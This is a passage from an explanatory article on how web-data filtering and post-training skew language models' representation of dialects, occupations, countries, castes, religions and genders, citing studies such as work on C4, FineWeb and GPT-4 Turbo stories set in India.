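If these figures are right, the blocklist kept 58 percent of pages in African American English and 94 percent of pages in White-aligned English, so a page in African American English was about 0.6 times as likely to be kept. This bias is substantial, but it explains little of the dialect's near absence from C4. The dialect makes up 0.07 percent of C4's documents, and *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found only 0.11 percent in the version without the blocklist. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from earlier steps,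 such as what people publish on the web and which pages C4's other rules remove. Many Black Americans also write in mainstream English, especially in formal settings, so the dialect's share of documents doesn't measure how much of C4 Black Americans wrote.

Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of the dialect, all with some training in linguistics, judge 1,054 texts that the tweet-based model had assigned to it. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts the model was least confident about, but in only 23 percent of those it was most confident about. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42 percent in the table therefore describes a mixture of real dialect and other pages, and some of what the blocklist removed was probably spam or song lyrics.

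The same audit covered 12 public corpora and suggests that classifiers can have a much larger effect than blocklists. In a sample of FineWeb, 0.03 percent of documents appeared to be in African American English, compared with 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which applies an educational filter. At face value, the filter was about one thirtieth as likely to keep these documents as the rest. The true gap could be smaller, because the dialect model mislabels lists of search terms as African American English, and an educational filter would remove those lists too. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English, particularly when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

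*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares the two kinds of filter by counting how many mentions of people, places and organisations each removes from a sample of web text. C4's word list removed between 1 and 4.2 percent of these mentions. The classifiers, which compare pages with a reference set, removed between 11.2 and 44.6 percent but left most of the toxic text in place.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's word list flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures are not overall removal rates, because the study left out sentences that no filter flagged. A separate list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning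 cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones that the filters flagged, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### School newspapers in richer and poorer areas

Web pages rarely include their author's income or education. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used American high school newspapers, because the writers are of similar age and write for similar readers, and census data are available for the schools' neighbourhoods. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and scored them with a close copy of GPT-3's filter. The copy distinguished reference text from random web text with 92 percent accuracy.

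For 968 of the schools, they ran a regression of the average score on features of the school and its surroundings. The score runs from 0 to 100 percent. It was 1 percentage point higher, other things being equal, for each of the following differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
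- a school four times as large

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose two schools are the same size and type. One is in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The other is in an entirely rural county where 15 percent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of nearly 13 points between them. Even so, all the features together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

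An article's topic had a larger effect on its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The regression on schools doesn't control for topic, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may reflect what students write about rather than how they write. Either way, the filter removes more writing from poorer and more rural places, so the effect on a model's picture of society is much the same.

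The filter's preferences do not appear to be a side effect of selecting accurate text, which could have justified them. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 17,600 articles from news sites that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable, and its scores for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. It also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction. On 12,100 English exam essays, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended mostly on the essay question. Essays about advertising scored far higher than essays about travelling in a group, a topic that tends to invite personal stories.

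### Authors who describe themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves, and ran one other page from each site through ten quality and language filters. They extracted occupations and other social roles from individuals' "about" pages, and identified a country for 6.5 million of the sites.

The study compared filters with different thresholds by looking at which pages fell in the top and bottom tenth of each filter's scores. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, each tenth would contain about 10 percent of the pages from every occupational group.

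| Reference set | Roles with many pages in the top tenth | Roles with many pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) | Home inspector (33%), estate agent (24%) |
| Reddit links | Game developer (43%), data scientist (35%) | Home inspector (31%), estate agent (25%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%) |
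| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%) |

If a developer kept only the top tenth of pages as ranked by the first of these filters, a news correspondent's page would be almost four times as likely to be kept as the average page. The resulting training data would include a lot of writing by journalists and game developers and rather little by home inspectors. These figures describe only who wrote a page, though, and a correspondent may well write about home inspectors.

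The filters did not consistently favour the powerful. Pages from more prestigious occupations scored higher, but the relationship was small. Contrary to what Lucy and colleagues expected, all the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, partly because company sites tend to be short and repetitive. There was no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

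Geographic differences were largest for filters meant only to keep English text. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages or included translations. Others were in English, but the filter misclassified passages full of local names. For all the language filters, pages associated with Asia had the lowest scores, even after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

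C4 has a similar geographical skew. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of its pages were hosted and found 51.3 percent in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures probably exaggerate the imbalance in where authors live.

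### When stricter filtering makes a model worse

Developers accept these losses because they expect better text to produce a better model. But a classifier's score is only a proxy for text quality, and stricter filtering relies on that proxy more heavily. Gao tested what happens as filtering becomes stricter.

He scored Common Crawl pages with a classifier trained to recognise pages that Reddit users had linked to. He then built six training sets with increasingly strict filters, which discarded between 41 and 93 percent of the pages. He processed more raw pages for the stricter filters, so every set contained 40 gigabytes of text. The models all had 1.3 billion parameters and the same amount of training, so a shortage of data can't explain the differences between them.

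As filtering became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell. Some tests showed no clear trend, but the most heavily filtered model did best on almost none of them. Even the strictest filter tested was looser than the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Gao names the regressional form of Goodhart's law as the likely cause of the decline: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. This can't fully explain the decline, because if the errors were independent of quality and rarely large, pages with higher scores would still be better on average, and stricter filtering would bring diminishing gains but no decline. There must be another cause, such as the very large errors in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem or a loss of variety in the remaining text.

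His second experiment points to a loss of variety. He measured how much of each filtered set resembled text from books. Junk pages look nothing like books, so a filter that selected good writing should have raised this share, but it stayed level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of pages and then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. The filter was discarding good text that didn't look like the pages people share on Reddit. This loss affects the picture of society as well as test scores, since whole kinds of writing disappear, along with the people who appear in them.

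### Higher scores without better prediction

Experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the filtered corpus would not represent the population well even if developers chose a reference set that did.

Researchers filtered a large web corpus with classifiers based on five different reference sets and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. As the filter became stricter, the models generally scored higher on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the reference text, which should have improved too if filtering worked by finding text similar to it. For every reference set except the one made up of ARC-Easy questions, prediction improved only up to a point and then got worse. For two of these four sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text less well than a model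 trained on unfiltered pages.

The explanation lies in what the classifier estimates. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of a page x in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability in the web corpus. A perfect classifier trained on equal amounts of both gives the page a score of

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

This score rises with the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x). A page can therefore rank highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. In an invented example with three kinds of page, the two properties come apart:

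| Kind of page | Reference set | Whole web | Ratio | After keeping top 41% | After keeping top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook explanations | 10% | 1% | 10 | 2% | 100% |
| Ordinary articles | 80% | 40% | 2 | 98% | 0% |
| Chat and advertising | 10% | 59% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate filter brings the corpus closer to the reference set by removing the chat and advertising. A strict filter leaves only textbook explanations, which make up a tenth of the reference set. A model trained only on those explanations would predict most of the reference set badly, but it might do very well on a science exam.

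Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by the classifier's score. They found that as the filter became stricter, models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. In effect, the classifier had filtered the reference set as well as the web. The high-scoring groups were also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

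Filtering can even make the selected text more useful than the reference text. The researchers selected the top 20 percent of their web corpus as a reference set large enough to train on. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They also used the set as the reference for a classifier, and a model trained on the top 1 percent of pages ranked by that classifier reached 53.8 percent. They conclude that filters help mainly by removing noise.

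A developer who does want the corpus to resemble the reference set can use importance sampling, which draws web pages in proportion to how common their kind is in the reference set, instead of keeping everything above a cut-off. In the same experiments, this method led to better prediction of the reference text, but with a curated reference set it gave lower benchmark scores than the classifier. Developers who choose filters by benchmark score would therefore reject the method that better preserves the reference set's proportions.

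### The case for filtering

Filtering makes most sense when computing power is limited. The cost of training is roughly

C = 6 × N × M

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of tokens processed and M the number of parameters. For a model of a given size, a fixed budget therefore buys a fixed number of tokens. If the web contains more text than that, every page of spam takes the place of something more useful.

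*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtering helped even though it left the models with less text. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of data. For one series, they took a version of C4 without its blocklist and filtered it using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. They tested the models on questions from various fields. The table shows the percentage change in their scores compared with a model trained on the unfiltered version.

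| Share of C4 kept | All questions | Biomedical | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | −6.7 |
| 73%, with the highest-scoring pages removed | −3.1 | −2.2 | +2.1 |

The mildest filter worked best, which fits the view that the benefit comes from removing the worst pages. The effects on particular subjects were hard to predict. The model's answers improved most on biomedical questions, even though the classifier gave biomedical text low scores, and got worse on questions about books, which it scored highly. Filtering for quality also made the models produce more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues conclude that no single filter suits every purpose.

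### Training on the whole crawl

These results come from models that are small by current standards. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering still helps when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. Testing this on all of Common Crawl would have been too expensive, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of the crawl and applied five filters to that sample.

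| Filter | Share of the pool kept |
|---|---|
| Requires common English words | 50.4% |
| Removes repetitive pages | 45.3% |
| Removes pages that don't seem to be in English | 28.2% |
| Combined rules of the RefinedWeb corpus | 13% |
| Full procedure of DCLM-Baseline, including a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, from short runs to many passes through the same text. With little computing power, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. For most of the filters, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to reach that point.

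The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave that filter 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had kept from the pool, but the unfiltered pool still performed better.

Deliberately adding documents made of random letter strings did little harm to the larger models. Adding web pages with their words in random order even helped, although it hurt the smallest model. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from this without picking up the scrambled word order.

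The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the entire 240-trillion-token crawl would become better than filtering at around 10^30 operations, which is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. The estimate extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, and it covers only the comparison with RefinedWeb. Developers have good reason to keep filtering until training runs reach that scale.

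"Better" here mainly means better at predicting text from C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered, and Cosmopedia, which was written by a language model. The experiment therefore shows that unfiltered text can improve a model's prediction of curated writing, but it does not measure whether the model's picture of the world becomes more accurate. A model could understand the dialects and occupations that filters remove much better, and its score would hardly change.

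Mohri and colleagues checked factual accuracy on a small scale. They searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions and used a language model to classify whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. They expect contradictory pages to do more harm than junk, because a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it.

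Filters that check pages one at a time can't detect wrong proportions. Every page about a nurse may be true even if the pages together include far too few men, so there is no false page for a filter to remove or a large model to learn to ignore. Dropping the filters would restore the pages they remove, but it wouldn't correct the imbalances in what people publish. Of the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 had the largest share of documents in African American English, at only 0.18 percent.

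## Countries, castes and religions in generated text

Some parts of the world produce far more web text than others, so the text is unbalanced even before developers filter it. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) compares 16.65 billion words from web pages and 4.14 billion words from tweets with United Nations population figures. The researchers assigned web pages to countries by domain ending, such as .ca for Canada, and collected tweets from the areas around 10,000 cities.

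| Region | Share of people | Share of web words | Share of Twitter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% |

Eastern Europe has nearly 100 times the selection weight of South Asia in the web text and more than 9 times on Twitter. The web figures are rough because the researchers had to leave out addresses ending in .com, which don't identify a country. This is probably why North America's share looks so small. But India alone falls 17 percentage points short of its population share in the web text and 14 points short on Twitter, which doesn't have the address problem.

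In both web text and Twitter, the amount of text from a country correlates with its population at 0.39, but the amounts in the two sources correlate with each other at only 0.05. Adjusting population for internet access raises the correlation for web text to 0.49, and adjusting it for income raises the correlation for Twitter to 0.60. A corpus that combined the two would have a different skew from either, but would still contain too little text from India.

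Language models also predict some populations' writing better than others'. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) tested models from two families, Facebook's OPT and BigScience's BLOOM, on English tweets from 927 places. To keep the topics comparable, each sample had 250 tweets, one for each of 250 common words such as "family". The study measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For the largest OPT model, the average perplexity for the United States was 1.17 standard deviations below the overall mean, while India's was 1.06 above it and Malaysia's 1.38 above.

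The two families had different training corpora but similar patterns, with correlations mostly in the upper 0.80s. Model size made little difference within the range tested, up to 3 billion parameters. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) likewise reports that larger models do not overcome the geographical bias in their training data. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Dunn and colleagues found no real relationship between perplexity and a country's population or wealth, or the amount of air travel to a place. Perplexity also can't distinguish difficulty with the local variety of English from difficulty with unfamiliar place names.

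### Geographical erasure

A model could predict Indian tweets badly and still mention India as often as it should. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave ten base models the words "I live in" and calculated the probability that each of 127 countries would come next. They used each country's share of all English speakers in the 127 countries, taken from a Wikipedia list, as the ground truth because the models had learned mainly from English text.

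A country counts as erased if its true share is more than three times the probability the model gives it. The total erasure is

ER = sum over erased countries of p_true × ln(p_true / p_model)

Suppose a country has 6 percent of the English speakers and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. The ratio is 6, so the country counts as erased and adds 0.06 × ln 6, or 0.108, to the total. If the model gave it 3 percent, the ratio would be 2, below the threshold of three, and the country would add nothing. A country with 0.1 percent of the speakers and a probability of 0.01 percent has a higher ratio, 10, but adds only 0.002 because it has so few of the speakers. Schwöbel and colleagues chose the threshold of three because it brings the total close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

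GPT-2 was nine times as likely to continue the prompt with "Canada" as with "Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The researchers repeated the test with 955 versions of the prompt, such as "She lives in", and found erasure with all of them. In total, 22 of the countries were erased by at least one model, and all ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini. Erasure again varied little with model size, up to the largest model's 20 billion parameters.

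The training corpus appears to explain nearly all of this erasure. The researchers counted how often the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-NeoX, mentions each country. Measured against the English-speaking population, erasure was 0.46 for both the Pile and the model. Measured against the Pile, the model's erasure was only 0.08, so GPT-NeoX seems to have reproduced the corpus's proportions without exaggerating them much. Schwöbel and colleagues present this as a correlation, since they did not train a model on an altered corpus. Their count includes every mention of a country, such as in news about foreign wars, not just statements about where someone lives. Erasure could be worse in generated text than in the model's probabilities, because many systems discard unlikely words before choosing one.

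To fix this, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 further to minimise the erasure formula. This nearly removed the problem for new wordings with familiar verbs, but helped less with verbs that were not in this training. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 5 percent. Developers also need trusted figures for every characteristic they want to correct, so a model corrected for countries could still misrepresent religions.

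### Stories about births, weddings and deaths in India

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, looked for errors of this kind in 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. They requested 500-word stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states (Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan). In India these rituals are closely tied to religion and caste, the hereditary groups into which much of Indian society is divided, so a story about one of them will usually reveal the characters' religion even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

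Half of the requests were simply for a story. The other half also asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. Each kind of request came in three versions:

- The baseline version asked for a story 100 times, with no record of earlier answers.
- The second version included the earlier stories and asked for "another" one.
- The third version included the earlier stories and asked for "a different" one.

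The researchers deliberately did not say what should be different, because a model told to change the religion would have done so, and its output would not have shown what it writes by default.

They then read the stories for signs of identity. Vedic chants or the names of Hindu gods marked a story as Hindu, for example, and a mosque marked it as Muslim. They set aside about 8 percent of the stories as unclear. For caste, they looked up each name in government lists, which distinguish Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes (OBCs). These are official categories for disadvantaged groups, and everyone else, including the socially dominant castes, falls into the General category. If a name appeared in neither the lists nor a web search, they classed it as invented. The rate of invented names was 18.2 percent in Odisha and below 5 percent in the other states.

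The ground truth was India's 2011 census. It is weakest on the split between Other Backward Classes (OBCs) and the General category, because the regular census counted Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not OBCs.

In the baseline stories, General castes appeared too often in every state. The excess over their population share ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh in stories about births, and from 23 in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh in those about deaths. The baseline stories about deaths also used words such as "respected" and "revered" more often than the later ones did.

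Asking for another or a different story changed the proportions but did not reliably improve them. In stories about births in Rajasthan, asking for "a different story" brought all four groups close to the census. Asking for "another story" overcorrected in Rajasthan and Odisha, leaving too few General castes. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes could still be 43 points above their population share after such a request. In stories about deaths in Tamil Nadu, asking for another story reduced the excess of General castes but made Scheduled Castes and OBCs even rarer.

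Religion changed less. Hindus appeared too often in all the baseline sets, and the requests for variety had little effect on this in three of the states. In Odisha, where tribes make up 22 percent of the population, the requests produced more stories about tribal rituals but hardly any more about Muslims. Many of the new stories called their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe or describing an actual community.

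One result went against the researchers' expectations. Many Indian families disapprove of marriage between castes, but the model wrote about such marriages far more often than they occur. Seth and colleagues suggest that it may choose the bride's and groom's castes independently. If p_i is the share of group i, two independent draws come from different groups with probability

sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)

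If three groups make up 30, 45 and 25 percent of a population, two people drawn at random will belong to different groups 64.5 percent of the time. Similar calculations with each state's population shares roughly matched the proportion of mixed couples in the stories. However, the model's characters did not follow those population shares, which weakens random pairing as an explanation. Reporting bias could also be responsible, since a couple who overcome their families' objections make a better story. The requests for variety produced many weddings of this kind.

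### Did the model exaggerate its training data?

Seth and colleagues conclude that the bias is "winner-take-all", meaning that a small advantage in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. Their main evidence is the near-absence of Muslims, who make up 14 percent of India's population, from the generated stories. They argue that a shortage of data can't explain this, because Wikipedia and other common training sources contain plenty of text about Indian Muslims. If they are right, a more representative corpus would not be enough to fix the bias. For example, if 14 percent of the people in the relevant text were Muslim and the rest Hindu, a model that squared those odds would still give Muslims only 2.6 percent of the stories.

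The argument shows that the corpus contains text about Muslims, but not how much. The relevant figure is their share of English text about, say, birth rituals in Uttar Pradesh, which could be far below 14 percent. OpenAI does not publish the training data, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they have no good information about it. They compared the stories with the census, so the gap they measured combines the habits of writers, the effects of filters and any sharpening by the model.

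We can't tell from the stories alone how much of the skew comes from the corpus and how much from the model sharpening it. Suppose General castes make up 25 percent of a state's population but 80 percent of its stories. Their odds have risen from 1 to 3 to 4 to 1, a factor of 12. A selection weight of 12 in the corpus would produce this without any sharpening. A weight of 6 would give odds of 2 to 1 in the corpus, and a model that squared those odds would also reach 4 to 1. Neither weight is implausible, given the regional differences in web text.

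The caste results also fit poorly with a strict winner-take-all account, because asking the model for another story could push General castes' share of the stories below their share of the population. The model could write about other groups when the prompt included its earlier stories.

Where the corpus is public, researchers can test for exaggeration directly. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the share of women in 220 occupations in American labour statistics, in the Dolma corpus and in text from OLMo, a model trained on Dolma. Women's share was lower in the corpus than in the statistics, and slightly lower still in the base model's text. Versions of the model trained to follow instructions mentioned women more often than the base model. The comparison is inexact because the researchers counted gendered words differently in the corpus and the output,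 and gave the base model different prompts. Still, it suggests that a base model may exaggerate the imbalance in its corpus only slightly, and that post-training can increase or reduce that imbalance.

Seth and colleagues' inference is therefore plausible but unproven. They also tested only one model, with prompts in English.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Newer models still converge strongly on common answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one-word replies. The models came from more than twenty laboratories and included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each answered every request up to eight times.

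Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95 percent of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When models were asked only to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer often gave the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup. In an earlier round with 44 models, most requests for an unusual fruit produced durian (44 percent) or rambutan (34 percent).

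All of these answers are valid, so the right amount of variety is a matter of judgement. As a benchmark, Parikh used the first answers that American students gave in a study from around 2004. In 18 of 20 shared categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. Only 31 percent of students named oak first. Orange was the first fruit for 14 percent of students but appeared in 3 of 828 model answers.

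Countries were an exception. About two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, but it appeared in two of the models' 820 answers, most of which were Japan, France or Canada. A model has no home country, so its answer reflects something other than how often people give each answer.

The models were not simply giving the most common word in written English either. In only 14 of 96 categories, the top answer was also the one used most often in general English. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot made up 92 percent of the vegetables named and potato less than 1 percent. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to general word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12 percent of responses instead of 63. The preference could still come from the training data. Writers may favour carrots when they need an example of a vegetable,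 and general word counts would not show that.

### Where sharpening comes from

Sharpening could occur during next-word training, during post-training, or when a program draws words from the model's probabilities. Always taking the most likely word would sharpen the output. But Parikh, like Seth and colleagues, used a temperature of 1, at which the program should draw words in proportion to their probabilities. Commercial services don't always follow the requested setting, though. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before.

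Next-word training seems to determine which answers a model favours. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. One test compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In a small OLMo model, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest in the first 7 percent of next-word training and then changed little, even during post-training. It was stronger for words that occur together more often in the corpus. Filtering had no consistent effect. Keeping only the top tenth of pages raised the score on one stereotype test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

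This test can't measure sharpening well, because a model that prefers the stereotype by 51 to 49 gets the same result as one that prefers it by 99 to 1. The score can therefore stay the same even if post-training makes existing preferences much stronger.

Open models allow a closer look at post-training because their developers publish versions from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and trains the model on example requests and answers. Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning follows. Parikh put the same 96 requests to each version of OLMo 3.1 32B:

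| Stage | Answers matching the 105 models' commonest answer | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 14% |
| After preference training | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. Part of it reflects the base model's difficulty in answering requests at all.

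In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three post-trained branches of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The branch fine-tuned on reasoning examples from only two other models lost 62 percent of the base model's variety during fine-tuning. A branch with more varied examples lost 38 percent during fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points during preference training. A third branch went straight to reinforcement learning and kept 93 percent. Rewarding good answers therefore doesn't have to destroy variety, and the choice of training examples seems to matter a great deal.

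Some of this loss of variety is harmless because the lost answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on one programming test and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

Reasoning before answering may also reduce the variety of models' answers. In Parikh's study, 22 of 25 models with optional reasoning gave more conventional answers when it was on. But when Karouzos and colleagues turned reasoning off in their reasoning model, the lost variety did not return, which suggests that the loss was already in the model's learned probabilities.

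Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors in a fixed format. None of the metaphors were about time, but the fine-tuned model often compared time to a river. The researchers then added one example for each of five topics. When the example used the comparison the model already preferred, that comparison made up between 48 and 92 percent of new answers. The model adopted an unlikely comparison, of time to a sandwich, only after the researchers included five to seven copies of the example.

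The effect also appeared without any fine-tuning. The base model gave varied metaphors for time when it completed a plain sentence, but when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, 87 percent of its metaphors were about a river. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and this opening seems to make it imitate one who makes predictable choices.

Parikh's results support part of this account. He compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The answer that the 105 models gave most often already ranked first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that percentage, but in OLMo 3.1 32B it increased the top answer's average share of the probability from 44 to 58 percent.

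Post-training still affects how strong the sharpening is. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Fortier and colleagues' experiments were also small, with five topics and far fewer examples than developers use for commercial models.

This evidence makes it more likely that GPT-4 Turbo exaggerated the share of the castes and religions most common in its training text, but it can't show by how much. Researchers could measure the exaggeration in an open model by asking for the same Indian stories at each stage of its training and comparing how often each caste and religion appears in them and in similar passages of its training text.

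## The ages of working women and men

To compare GPT-4 Turbo's Indian stories with the census, researchers had to infer each character's caste from a name. Ages are easier to check, because people have dates of birth and statistical agencies publish workers' ages every year. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) tested whether online pictures, online text and language models portray women as younger than men, and whether women in the American workforce are in fact younger.

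### Men and women at work are about the same age

The belief that working women are younger than working men is a claim about numbers, so it can be checked against data on workers' ages. Many other stereotypes are harder to test because people disagree about how to measure the trait, as with intelligence, or because the stereotype is partly a value judgement.

In the United States as a whole, men in the labour force are barely older than women. Their median ages in 2023 were 41.7 and 41.4, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median age of the labor force, by sex, race, and ethnicity* (2024). Ten years earlier, the women were 0.3 years older. Guilbeault and colleagues also found no correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. Men are therefore unlikely to be older in most occupations. If they were, the national medians could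 be this close only if women were concentrated in occupations with older workers, and they are not.

Particular occupations could still have age gaps between women and men that cancel out overall, and medicine does have one. Men made up 79.3 percent of White American physicians aged 65 and over in 2018, but women were a slight majority of those aged 34 and under, according to *Diversity in Medicine* (2019), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges. An image search that returns older male doctors and younger female ones is therefore partly accurate. Guilbeault and colleagues say they could not check individual jobs because no census data gave ages by occupation and sex together.

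### Images and videos

The researchers took 3,495 social categories, including occupations and general roles such as "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. For each category, they collected the top 100 results from Google Images, then searched again with "female" and "male" in front of the word. Three online workers sorted each face into one of seven age groups. The researchers also added several existing collections, some built to train face-recognition software, for a total of about 1.4 million images and video stills.

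| Source | How age was measured | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google, searches such as "doctor" | Human judgement | 0.37 of an age group |
| Google, "female doctor" and "male doctor" | Human judgement | 0.29 of an age group |
| Wikipedia | Human judgement | 0.71 of an age group |
| Celebrities on IMDb, a film and television site | Dates of birth and photograph | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities on Google | Dates of birth and photograph | 5.35 years |
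| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Dates of birth and photograph | 3.27 years |
| Images from across the web | Software | 5.12 years |

The age groups have different widths, so a gap of 0.37 of a group is between three and seven years for adults of working age. The gap was smaller but still present when the search specified the gender, so it isn't just a result of women appearing mainly in searches for youthful roles.

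The celebrity collections have the most reliable ages but the least typical people. If film studios cast young women and older men, accurate photographs of actors will show an age gap. Guilbeault and colleagues accept that the gaps in these collections probably reflect hiring and status in the entertainment industry. The photographs still affect what people see online and what developers can collect for training, but they are weak evidence that the web misrepresents ordinary workers.

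### Comparison with official figures

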